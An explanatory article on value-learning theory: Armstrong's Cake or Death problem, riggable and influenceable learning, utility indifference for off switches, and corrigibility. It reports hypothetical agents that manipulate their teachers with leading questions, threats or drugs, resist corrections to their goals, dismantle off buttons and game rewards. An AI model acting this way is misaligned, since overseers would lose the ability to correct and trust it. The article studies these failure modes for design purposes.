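All of these results take U as given. Soares points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as its designers programmed it, which may not match what they intended. His example is a machine with the task of finding a process that eliminates cancer cells from a human body. Many such processes would also kill the patient. A designer can add a condition about the patient's health, but must then define "health" and everything else that the machine should not sacrifice for the cure.

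The robot's U has the same problem on a smaller scale. If U counts only clean pans, the robot has no reason to avoid flooding the floor or waking the baby. If U counts each washing, the robot might even gain by dirtying pans to wash them.

Protecting U makes these mistakes more serious. A realistic agent won't accept a replacement for a bad utility function, for the same reason that it won't replace a good one. If the owner tries to add a rule about flooding, the robot scores the new rule with its present U and finds that the rule would lead to fewer clean pans. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance to correction as an open problem with their own proposal. A later technical report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), treated misspecified rewards as a separate problem from wireheading and delusion boxes, and described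 remedies for each.

### When U counts approval

Designers may be tempted to let people judge the outcomes, which is easier than defining a clean kitchen. They would then write a U that counts the evenings on which the owner approves of the robot's work.

The robot then once again has a reason to manipulate its owner. Suppose honest work earns approval on 80 evenings out of 100, while a month spent talking the owner into lower standards would earn it on 95. The robot scores both plans with its present U and chooses to persuade the owner. It hasn't rewritten U, edited its memory or tampered with its sensors. The owner really approves and the robot observes this accurately, so none of Dewey's three arguments applies.

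Wording U more carefully solves only part of the problem. If U counts what the owner actually feels, the agent no longer gains from threats. If U counts what the owner would feel after learning all the facts, the agent also no longer gains from hiding dirty pans. In both cases, it can still gain by changing the owner's standards. Hibbard's two-step method does not prevent this, because the changed standards are a real feature of the world, which an accurate model would include.

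Welch's own proposal in *Learning What to Value* has this weakness. He thought writing human ethics into a robot would be too hard, because a person's ethics are spread through the wiring of the whole brain and keep changing with experience. He suggested putting sensors in people's brains, broadcasting their internal reward signals, and having robots maximize some combined total. He saw that the robots might block or fake the broadcasts, and said someone would have to protect the signals. But even if the broadcasts were perfectly secure, the robots would still have a reason to stimulate the brains directly, a kind of case Hibbard later examined.

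### From one utility function to many

Dewey's response to the difficulty of writing U was the value learner, which works with a whole set of candidate utility functions instead of one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compares this approach to how children learn values. The formula is:

- Value learner: value of a = Σ P₁(h | a) × [Σ P₂(U | h) × U(h)]

The first probability, P₁, is the same prediction of histories as before. The second, P₂(U | h), is the probability that U is the correct utility function given everything in history h. The inner sum averages all the candidates' scores for each history, giving more weight to candidates with better evidence.

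P₂ depends on the complete future history, not just on what the agent knows now, and this affects what the agent chooses to do. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. A delivery to the right place scores 1, a delivery to the wrong place scores 0, and finding out where the person is subtracts 0.05. If the drone scored every future with its present half-and-half beliefs, going to either destination would be worth 0.5 and finding out first would be worth 0.45, so it would never ask. Under Dewey's formula, P₂ gives the correct destination a probability near 1 in histories where the drone finds out, so finding out first is worth about 0.95, while guessing is worth 0.5.

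This does not make the value learner hedonistic, even though it uses beliefs it doesn't have yet, because P₂ is a fixed rule for interpreting evidence. If the drone rewrote its own software to be certain that the person was at home, the rewrite would be an event in the history, and a sensible P₂ would not treat it as evidence of where the person was. *value learners and wireheading* makes the point formally. Once the designers have fixed P₂ and the set of candidates, the expression in square brackets depends only on h, so it is a single utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility agent with a very complicated U, and Dewey's arguments against rewriting U apply to it.

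They would not apply if engineers implemented learning by replacing one utility function with another as evidence came in. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent of that kind would want to modify itself to stop learning, because each replacement threatens its present goals. Approximations can cause a similar problem. The forum post describes an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Its horizon moves one step further out with each step it takes, so its later self will work toward outcomes that don't count in its present calculation. This gives the agent a reason to modify itself so that its horizon stays where it is.

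The designers of a value learner have to write P₂ instead of U. In the abstract of his draft, Dewey claimed only that the requirements are "in some ways less demanding". Designers don't need to know what people value, but they do need to know what counts as evidence of it, and most of that evidence comes from people the agent can influence. Dewey noted that an agent with a well-behaved P₂ can't deliberately raise the probability of a utility function it would like to be true. The forum post suggests checking a particular design by imagining a button that rewrites human brains and working out whether pressing it would raise the agent's expected utility. It may well do so if P₂ treats what people say as reliable evidence of their values, whatever has been done to them.

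## How can an AI that learns values gain by steering its teachers?

An AI that learns values gains by steering its teachers when some of the utility functions it might learn are easier to satisfy than others and its actions affect which one it learns. Armstrong called this motivated value selection in his 2015 paper, because the agent's present values influence its later ones. He argued that this makes learning values different from learning facts.

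Suppose the kitchen robot doesn't know whether the dishwasher works, or whether its owner wants the pans washed or just stacked. It would do better if the dishwasher worked, but being told that it works won't fix it. The robot would also do better if the owner wanted the pans stacked, because stacking is easier than washing. Hearing the owner say so may be enough to make stacking the robot's goal, so the robot has a reason to steer the owner toward that answer, whatever the owner would otherwise have said.

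Designers can't avoid the problem by starting the agent with no values, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn. Armstrong thought the problem would be worst for an agent that learns on the job, because it acts on its present values while people teach it new ones.

### How to get the preferred answer

Armstrong listed several methods for an agent that learns by asking questions:

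- Choosing whom to ask. The agent takes each question to people who are likely to give the answer it prefers.
- Choosing when to ask. It waits until someone is particularly tired, or particularly alert.
- Choosing the wording. It asks leading questions, uses ambiguous terms or describes a hypothetical case that invites a certain reply.
- Bribing or threatening the person who answers.
- Taking over the communication channel and sending itself the answers.

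An AI could also choose which examples to ask its teachers about. In one version of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics, someone can save several people by pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person. In another, they have to push someone in front of the train. The two cases are formally similar, but people tend to react to them differently. An AI that generalizes from simple cases could ask about the one that leads to the rule it prefers.

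*Proper value learning through indifference*, a forum post from 2014, describes a method where the agent changes the order in which it processes its evidence, without involving the teacher. Programmers might not notice, because a capable agent may understand better than they do how its updating will turn out.

Designers could forbid bribes, but an agent that asks questions has to choose whom to ask, when to ask, and how to word the question. The milder methods of steering its teachers are therefore hard to separate from ordinary learning.

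### Cake or Death

Armstrong's main example takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether to bake cakes for people or kill them. One candidate utility function gives 1 point per cake and the other gives 1 point per death, and the agent considers them equally likely to be correct. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is correct without losing any points, and the answer will settle the question.

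If the AI doesn't ask the programmer, it will cause three deaths. Its values are split evenly, so three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake is worth only 0.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the programmer recommends. It doesn't know what the programmer will say, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

| What happens | What the agent makes | Worth by its present values | Worth by the values it will then have |
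|---|---|---|---|
| It asks and hears "cake" | One cake | 0.5 | 1 |
| It asks and hears "death" | Three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| It doesn't ask | Three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the naive version of the problem, the agent judges its future acts by its present values. Asking is worth the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. It expects its later self to act on values it doesn't fully share yet, and it counts this as a loss.

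The naive agent's formula makes a small mistake by weighting the candidate utility functions by what the agent knows now. Dewey's value learner weights them by the whole future history. Armstrong noted that designers could easily make this substitution without realizing it.

*Cake, or death!*, the original 2012 forum post, calculates that asking is worth 2 with the corrected formula, the average of 1 and 3. The agent now asks, for the same reason that the sandwich drone finds out where its customer is.

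### When the agent can predict the answer

Even with the corrected formula, the agent can have a reason to avoid asking the programmer. Suppose it has worked out from earlier evidence that the programmer would say "cake". It updates its values only when it receives an answer, so they stay evenly split until it asks. The agent doesn't ask, because asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5 under its evenly split values. Armstrong called this the sophisticated Cake or Death problem.

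The agent doesn't have to be certain of the answer. If it expects to hear "cake" with probability p, asking is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3, or 3 − 2p. This falls below 1.5 once p is above 0.75.

If the rule accepts any answer, however the agent obtained it, the agent also has a reason to force the programmer to say "death", which is worth 3 points, twice as much as not asking. The agent can also gain by asking. If it could make three cakes or one death and predicted that the programmer would say "cake", asking would be worth 3 points and not asking would be worth 1.5. It would give up as much as 1.5 points to get the answer, and Armstrong warned that such sacrifices could include "very painful impacts on humanity".

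A later post, *cake or death toy model for corrigibility* (2016), gives the agent more control over its teachers. The world contains 100 people called Happy Harry, who would answer "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who would answer "death". Deaths are still easier to produce, and the agent can choose whom to ask, so it can go straight to Gertrude. Making it question someone at random would reduce the chance of hearing "death" to 1 in 101. But the agent also creates the next 1,000 people before it asks, and if it makes them all Gertrudes, that chance rises to about 91%.

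### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong looked for a remedy in Bayesian updating, where the corresponding problem doesn't arise. Suppose an agent will soon observe either O or not-O, and wants to know what it will then believe about a hypothesis H. Its expected future belief is:

- P(H | O) × P(O) + P(H | not-O) × P(not-O)
- = P(H and O) + P(H and not-O)
- = P(H)

The first line averages the two possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each observation is. The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability. Since exactly one of O and not-O will happen, the two terms add up to P(H), the agent's present belief. So the filing robot could not expect to push its own belief towards filing.

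This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong compared it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which roughly says that someone who knows what their future probabilities will be should adopt them now. He proposed the same requirement for values, under the name conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate utility function U and every action a:

- Expected future P(U is correct), if the agent takes action a = present P(U is correct)

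The agent can still learn. If it considers both answers equally likely, asking the programmer can move its belief in cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1. But once it knows that the programmer would say "cake", its belief in cake must already be 1, whether or not it asks. It therefore bakes a cake either way and gains nothing by staying silent.

A Bayesian agent satisfies the rule automatically when it learns facts, but designers have to make sure that it does so when it learns values, because they choose how it moves from evidence to values. A comment on the forum post *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* (2014) gives the example of a child who knows that their mother would forbid a cookie if asked. The child treats taking a cookie as wrong only once she has said so, and therefore takes it without asking. The commenter thought this was a poor way to reason, though many children and adults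 do it, and said that designers who want an AI to avoid it must build the rule into how the AI updates. In a separate exchange under the same post, a reader argued that confidently predicting a scolding should already count as evidence of having done wrong.

### Statements that mix values and facts

The condition still leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make, but it will find out before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it will make three of whichever is easier, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

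A reliable source is now ready to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". If the agent hears this, it will make one unit of the hard option, worth 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid the source, even though hearing the statement would not change its average belief about cake:

| | Belief in cake after hearing the statement | Belief in cake without hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| If cake is easy | 0 | 0.5 |
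| If death is easy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages match, so the agent satisfies conservation of expected ethics. But within each row, its choice changes the values it will learn. If the source were going to say that the easy option is the moral one, hearing this would be worth 3, so the agent would have a strong incentive to listen.

Armstrong's stronger condition applies the rule to each row of the table. For every utility function U, every action a and every fact F:

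- Expected future P(U is correct | F), if the agent takes action a = present P(U is correct | F)

If the agent knows what the source would say, then even if it never listens, the probability it assigns to cake being right must now be 0 given that cake is easy and 1 given that death is easy. It will make the hard option in either case, so it gains nothing by avoiding the source.

Armstrong believed this condition was new to the literature, but he doubted it was usable. He didn't know how to build an agent that met it, and he thought it might be too strong, in which case designers would have to limit the facts it covered. He also pointed out that designers may want a young agent to seek out its values actively. An agent that values learning for its own sake breaks the balance again, because it may avoid people who could make it doubt what it has learned. In the second half of the paper, he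 therefore proposed a different design that makes an agent indifferent to changes in its values. Everitt and Hutter built their 2016 agent around a similar conservation condition.

### The gap in Dewey's footnote

In a footnote to his 2011 paper, Dewey said that a value learner cannot purposely shift its beliefs about values. Armstrong's agent uses essentially Dewey's formula, yet it purposely shifts those beliefs by refusing to ask. The two results are compatible because Dewey's claim depends on the source of P₂(U | h), the probability that U is correct given history h.

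Before acting, the agent can calculate its expected future belief in U, which is Σ P₁(h | a) × P₂(U | h), summed over all histories. Suppose the designers start from a single model. It gives each U a starting probability P(U) that doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and says how likely each history is if U is correct, P(h | U, a). Bayes' rule then gives:

- P₂(U | h) = P(U) × P(h | U, a) ÷ P₁(h | a)

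When the agent multiplies this by P₁(h | a), that term cancels, which leaves Σ P(U) × P(h | U, a). The probabilities of all the histories add to one, so the sum is P(U). This doesn't depend on the action, so Dewey's claim holds.

But designers can also write P₂ directly into Dewey's formula, for example as "whatever the owner says is correct". Nothing then cancels, and the average can depend on the action. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner wants the pans washed. If it asks a neutral question, it will get a truthful answer. If it asks a leading question, an owner who wants the pans washed will say "don't bother" half the time, and an owner who doesn't want them washed will always say it.

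If a robot takes answers at face value, its expected belief that the owner wants the pans washed is 0.8 when it asks the neutral question and 0.4 when it asks the leading one, so it can lower its expected belief just by changing the wording. A robot that uses Bayes' rule takes the wording into account. If it asks the leading question and hears "don't bother", it still believes there is a 67% chance that the owner wants the pans washed. It would hear "don't bother" 60% of the time and be certain that the owner wants them washed the other 40%, so its average belief is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, the same as before it asked.

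*Value loading*, a text on the Future of Humanity Institute's wiki, credits Dewey with the statement that the value-learning equation avoids the naive problem but remains vulnerable to the more advanced one if the agent's actions can change its expected beliefs about which utility function is correct.

Armstrong himself criticized Dewey for failing to separate worlds that the agent can't tell apart. In a related point, a reader of Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* argued that if a "world" specifies what the programmer would say in response to every possible action, an agent that can predict "cake" already knows it is in a cake world, and the problem seems to disappear. In Armstrong's version, though, a world contains only what actually happens, so if the agent doesn't ask, its world contains no answer.

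### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. Its "reward functions" score complete histories, so they are utility functions in Dewey's sense. The paper defines a learning process as any rule that assigns a probability to each reward function once the history is complete. An earlier note on the project, *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, says this definition covers question-and-answer sessions, observation of human behaviour and cooperative learning.

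They defined two properties:

- A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to learn, whatever policy it follows. This generalizes conservation of expected ethics.
- A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, and the history merely provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. An environment specifies how the world would respond to any action the agent might take.

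The main example is a child who chooses between two careers by asking one parent and accepting the answer. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking turns out to be the right career, or 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine turns out to be right. The child's learning rule never changes, but the rule's properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

If the child is sure that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals an answer that was already settled.

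If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. It is unriggable because each parent is equally likely to say either career, so the average is the same whichever parent the child asks. It is influenceable because, in an environment where the mother is for banking and the father is for medicine, the rule makes banking correct if the child asks the mother and medicine correct if the child asks the father, so the environment alone doesn't determine the correct answer.

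Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition of 2015 rules this out because, when the coin lands heads and the agent plays white, the swap changes the probability that a white win is correct from 1 to 0.

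The researchers proved three main results:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and so the same best policy, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The new process may have to use unfamiliar reward functions, such as 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.
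- An agent that follows the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some reassignment of its reward functions makes the best policy do exactly that.

For an example of a certain loss, suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is correct. A child who knows both answers will still ask her, since banking then gives 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father gives 1. Yet asking the mother is worse by either standard, scoring 9 instead of 10 for a banker and 0 instead of 1 for a doctor. The child accepts the loss only because asking her changes which standard applies. The theorem includes reassignment because not every riggable process gives a reason to accept a certain loss. If both careers gave the same number of points, the child would have no reason to lose one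 by asking the mother.

### A counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues also showed how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must maximize whatever reward function is on a paper in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the paper itself. If it must instead maximize what people would have written had nobody turned it on, it learns nothing about the answer by writing the paper itself. Formally, designers choose a default policy. For each environment, the correct reward function is the one the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy.

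The researchers tested this on a small grid. The agent started with the father one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step cost 0.1 points. The default policy was to go to the mother, so they treated her answer as correct. They trained both kinds of agent with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and ran it 1,000 times for each setup. Judged by the mother's answer, the policies they learned scored as follows:

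| What the agent believes at the start | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
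| The parents agree, on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first standard agent makes a trip to hear something it already knows. The second expects a score of 4.9, because its values stay split between the careers as long as it doesn't ask. These runs illustrate the theorems more than they test them, since the researchers wrote the learning rules that produce the behaviour. They also gave the counterfactual agent the right default. A real counterfactual agent would have to predict accurately what people would have said, and would have to keep using that answer even if people later had good reason to change it.

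Uninfluenceability protects only the choice of reward function. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 results, notes that a proper learning process can still learn the wrong thing. An agent could, for instance, question one of two guards at random and believe him, even though one of them always lies. A reply to the post raised a more serious problem. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that it should maximize how much its teacher smiles. Nothing can influence what it learns, but it still has a reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

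### Do practical learners meet the conditions?

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong argued that an agent using inverse reinforcement learning might manipulate people into confirming an easy reward function. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that the usual Bayesian designs already avoided this problem. In a discussion of the paper, he replied that such agents normally treat a person's values as fixed before the agent first acts, so what the person says is evidence of those values and can't alter them. He could see only two ways for the problem to arise. Designers might specify directly how the agent should update on what it observes, or they might let the person's values depend on the agent's actions. He didn't expect them to do either.

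Another participant, who posts as jessicata, gave an example. An agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. Whether or not they receive it, the person will then report their preference with 80% accuracy. Giving them heroin has an expected value of −1, and the agent learns just as much without doing so, so it doesn't give them any. By contrast, an agent that took the report at face value would have a reason to do whatever made a favourable report most likely.

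Armstrong agreed that values fixed in advance would give the right structure, but said he had not seen a decent Bayesian approach that achieved it. He was concerned about how the agent would model people. Suppose the agent assumes that people are perfectly rational, and someone at gunpoint says they are extremely happy. The agent would conclude that the person likes being threatened, when a sensible model would imply that they are lying. It could treat this as a preference the person had all along, so it would satisfy the formal conditions and still behave much like an agent that manipulates people.

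The derivation for Dewey's formula shows that Christiano was right about the mathematics. But a practical system might use one model to predict people's behavior and another to interpret it. If the system has learned from experience that threats change answers, but its fixed rule for interpreting answers ignores threats, the terms no longer cancel and the system can gain by making threats.

Designers can easily satisfy both conditions by finishing the learning before the agent acts. If they fit a reward function to data collected beforehand and then freeze it, the agent can't influence what is learned. However, nobody can then correct the function when the agent finds an unintended way to score well, and designers often keep people involved to make such corrections. Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly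 be riggable". They hoped that later research might find compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

The counterfactual method could in principle keep some of the benefit of asking people, but designers would have to specify much more in advance. Even in the career example, they would have to define "parent" and "asking" precisely enough that the agent couldn't satisfy the definitions with a fake parent or an extracted answer. Armstrong and colleagues didn't solve that problem. They demonstrated the method only on a twelve-square grid where the programmers had defined both terms.

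## Can an AI be made indifferent to how its values change?

Designers can weaken an AI's reason to steer its teachers by adjusting its utility function so that it expects the same score whether or not its values change. The adjustment offsets any loss or gain from the change. Armstrong developed this idea for off switches in 2010 and extended it to value learning in the second half of his 2015 paper. The method is less demanding for designers than the condition he proposed in the first half, but the resulting agent is indifferent to whether it learns anything.

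### The off switch

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do this, and its plan would be simpler without that step.

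Designers can't just give destruction the same value as a successful revolt. To do that, they would need to know how much the AI values a revolt, and if they knew that, they could set that value to zero instead. Armstrong wanted a method that would work on a utility function too complicated for anyone to understand.

Some people had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button. Armstrong objected that this belief is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving false beliefs to a very intelligent system could have unpredictable effects. His early forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, adds that the AI might work out that people had influenced its beliefs and why. Since it would still prefer to survive, it might change those beliefs back. He therefore proposed changing the AI's values and leaving its beliefs accurate.

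In his 2015 version, the off button sends a signal along a wire, where a random physical event almost always lets it through but very occasionally blocks it. For each world in which the signal gets through, there is another that differs only in the outcome of this event. The adjusted utility function gives both worlds the value of the one in which the signal is blocked. Suppose the kitchen robot would normally score 10 if it kept working and 0 if its owner switched it off. After the adjustment, it scores 10 in both cases, so it has no reason to hide the button.

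The random event lets designers define something simple and physical instead of everything that might count as pressing the button. The AI also can't influence the event. In 2010 Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. If the AI discovered that nothing could block the signal, it would have to average utility over a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

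The adjusted AI knows that the button works but acts as if the signal will always fail. Armstrong suggested using the same method on an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A random process would very occasionally erase an answer before anyone read it. The oracle would place equal value on worlds where people read the answer and worlds where they didn't, so it would gain nothing by wording an answer to manipulate its readers.

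### From an off switch to a change of values

In the 2015 extension, an agent with utility function u receives a signal telling it to adopt another utility function, v. A random event again lets the signal through almost every time. Armstrong writes u → v for the case where it gets through and u → u for the rare case where the event blocks it permanently. When the change happens, the agent's utility function becomes:

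- v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u)

E stands for an expected value, which the agent calculates at the moment of the change. The three terms do different jobs:

- v is what the agent maximizes from now on.
- E(v | u → v) is how much v the agent expects to get after the change. Subtracting it cancels the benefit of moving to a utility function that is easy to satisfy.
- E(u | u → u) is how much u the agent would expect to get if it kept its old values. Adding it compensates the agent for giving them up.

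Suppose the agent expects 10 units of u if it keeps its present values and 4 units of v if it changes. A third utility function, w, is so easy to satisfy that the agent would expect 100 units of it.

| What happens | Expected score on the function it then has | Subtract | Add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps u | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| It changes to v | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| It changes to w | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

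Without the last two terms, the agent would resist v and try to get its teacher to choose w, for example by asking a leading question or finding a teacher who prefers w. The two terms remove any gain from these tactics.

The agent still has a reason to work hard after the change, because the two expected values are by then fixed numbers, and adding a fixed number to a utility function doesn't affect which actions score best. If the agent gets 6 units of v when it expected 4, its total is 12 instead of 10.

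### Why the agent neither seeks nor resists the change

Before the change, the expected value of v − E(v | u → v) is zero for any utility function v, because it is a quantity minus its own expected value. The agent can affect only E(u | u → u), so it judges every action by how much u it would produce if its values never changed. According to Armstrong's theorem, the agent maximizes only u before the change and only v afterward, assuming that the utility functions are bounded, or at least that the agent can't produce unlimited utility.

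The agent therefore doesn't prepare for the change, even when it knows it is coming. Suppose the agent can gain 3 units of u today or 5 next month, and its values will change next week. It will wait for the 5 units, but by next month it will be pursuing v and will never collect them.

The agent is indifferent only to changes made through the approved signal. As Armstrong intended, it still has a reason to stop an intruder from rewriting its values.

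Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, applied a similar correction to a robot at a concert venue. The robot first gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, then works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone wearing a wristband. Half of the people are adults, and the robot can judge by looks who is an adult with two-thirds accuracy. Humans check 1% of the cases where the robot hasn't checked an ID, and penalize it 1 point for each mistake. If the robot maximizes its combined reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because it then expects 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 if it judges by looks.

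Between the two jobs, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the robot a corrective reward that cancels what it expects to earn at the bar. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and later serves anyone wearing one. They also describe a method that relies on indifferent agents ignoring certain possibilities. Designers count only the rewards from people whom humans check, so the robot acts as if humans will check everyone and no longer gains by giving wristbands to people it thinks are too young.

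### What the agent is willing to sacrifice

Before the change, the agent cares only about u, so it will sacrifice any amount of v for a little more u. Suppose one plan would produce 10 units of u if the agent kept its values, or 4 units of v if they changed. A second plan would produce 10.1 units of u if they stayed the same, or no v if they changed. The agent values the first plan at 10 and the second at 10.1, so it chooses the second, giving up 4 units of v for an extra 0.1 of u. Armstrong called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but he accepted that it might be undesirable. An agent that cared how much v it would get could again prefer some future values to others.

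For the same reason, the agent won't maintain the equipment that lets people change its values. Armstrong acknowledged that it might dismantle its off button for raw materials. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that it also won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. Armstrong thought a small adjustment to the method might solve these problems, but he didn't supply one.

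Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, traces this fault to the subtracted term. If the agent does something disastrous by the standards of v, its expected v falls, but the subtracted term falls by the same amount, so the disaster doesn't lower the agent's overall utility.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to learn better values. The sandwich drone was willing to lose 0.05 points to find out where its customer was, but an indifferent agent won't give up 0.05 units of u to ask a question whose only effect would be to improve its values. Armstrong noted that designers could add a preference for learning. This would upset the balance between keeping and changing values, but he thought they could calculate the effect precisely.

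### Ways to exploit the compensation

The compensation depends on how much u the agent would have got without the change. One simple version uses the amount the agent expects if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues found that this gives the agent a reason to have someone press the button whenever it receives bad news. Arbital's example is an agent that buys a lottery ticket and commits to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The ticket then wins in every case where nobody presses the button, so the agent scores the plan as if the ticket were certain to win.

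Readers of Armstrong's forum post *Double indifference is better indifference* debated whether his random event prevents this. One reader imagined an agent that builds a helper. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material at random and makes one paperclip from each, so it makes 5.5 on average. If the agent programs it to press the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer, it makes 8 paperclips on average when it doesn't press the button, so the agent seems to gain. Armstrong replied that his compensation uses what would have happened if the helper had pressed the button and the signal had failed. The helper would then have made only 3 paperclips on average, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and the agent gains nothing.

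But this solution can give the agent a new reason to manipulate people. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a 2016 forum post, points out that the agent plans for a world in which people press the button and nothing happens. People in that world would probably then try to stop the agent in some other way, such as by bombing it, so the agent has a reason to manipulate them beforehand into not trying.

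To take an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner will press the kitchen robot's button. If the owner pressed it and it failed, the owner would unplug the robot, reducing its expected u from 10 to 2. The robot plans as if the button will fail, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Persuading the owner never to unplug it would raise this to 10, so the robot would be willing to give up as much as 4 units of u to persuade the owner. According to the same post, the agent will accept bad bets because it acts as if the button is unconnected to what people intend to do.

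In *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong accepted the criticism. His method uses a comparison world where people try to press the button and fail, but it should use one where they choose not to press it. He came to prefer a design that adjusts how much weight the agent gives to each reward function, so that the agent's actions can't change the average weights.

An agent can also manipulate the expected values in the formula. *Double indifference is better indifference* explains that an agent expecting a change gains by altering its own estimates to make u look more achievable and v less so. In the earlier example, if it raises its estimate of u from 10 to 12 and lowers its estimate of v from 4 to 3, it will still get 4 units of v, so its total will be 4 − 3 + 12 = 13 instead of 10. It can't distort its estimates too much, because it will need them later to make decisions. Armstrong proposed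 a second layer of compensation to remove the gain. He also showed that the original method is enough if the agent's present estimates always equal the expected value of its future estimates. This condition resembles conservation of expected ethics.

The timing of the compensation matters too. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), the agent receives compensation based on what it expects once it has reached a place where someone could press its button, so it may still gain by avoiding that place.

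### Later variants

Arbital describes work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on whether existing learning algorithms learn to avoid interruptions, in which a person briefly overrides the agent's actions. Q-learning doesn't, because it estimates each situation's value as if the agent will take the best action next, even if an interruption prevents this. Another algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so it can learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions. A simple change to Sarsa's update rule prevents this. The analysis assumes that the agents can't modify themselves.

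When several agents interact, an agent that is indifferent to its own interruptions may still gain by causing another's. Armstrong's *Indifference multiple changes multiple agents* (2019) describes two self-driving cars training for a race. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it for the lost chance of winning. One car, which has a 40% chance of winning, discovers that it can win with certainty by forcing the other onto the ice. The paper's solution is to add 0.6 to the reward of the car on the ice and subtract 0.6 from its rival's. To calculate these corrections, designers need to know both agents' reward functions and how each agent will respond to the other.

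More recent work tries to make agents prefer to accept changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives an agent two versions of every action, one that accepts updates sent through approved channels and one that rejects them. It first makes the agent indifferent between the two versions, then adds a small constant bonus for accepting. The agent otherwise chooses the same actions as before.

None of these methods determines whether an update is good. In Armstrong's formula, a harmful w is worth the same 10 points as a carefully chosen v, and the agent won't warn its teacher about a mistake if doing so would reduce u at all. It also pursues u without restraint until the change, so if u includes the owner's approval, the agent still has a reason to manipulate the owner. Indifference removes the incentive to influence which values come next, at least when designers get the compensation right.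 Armstrong wrote that the "much bigger" part of the challenge is making the agent arrive at values that are good for people.

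## Can reward serve as evidence without giving a reason to falsify it?

An indifferent agent has no reason to steer its teacher, but also no reason to learn. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an agent that keeps learning by treating reward as evidence about the correct utility function. A rule bars the agent from actions that would make this evidence misleading. It is as easy to teach as an ordinary reinforcement learner, because the teacher only has to send a number that reflects how good the result is.

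### Two kinds of belief

In their model, the agent takes one action and receives one reward:

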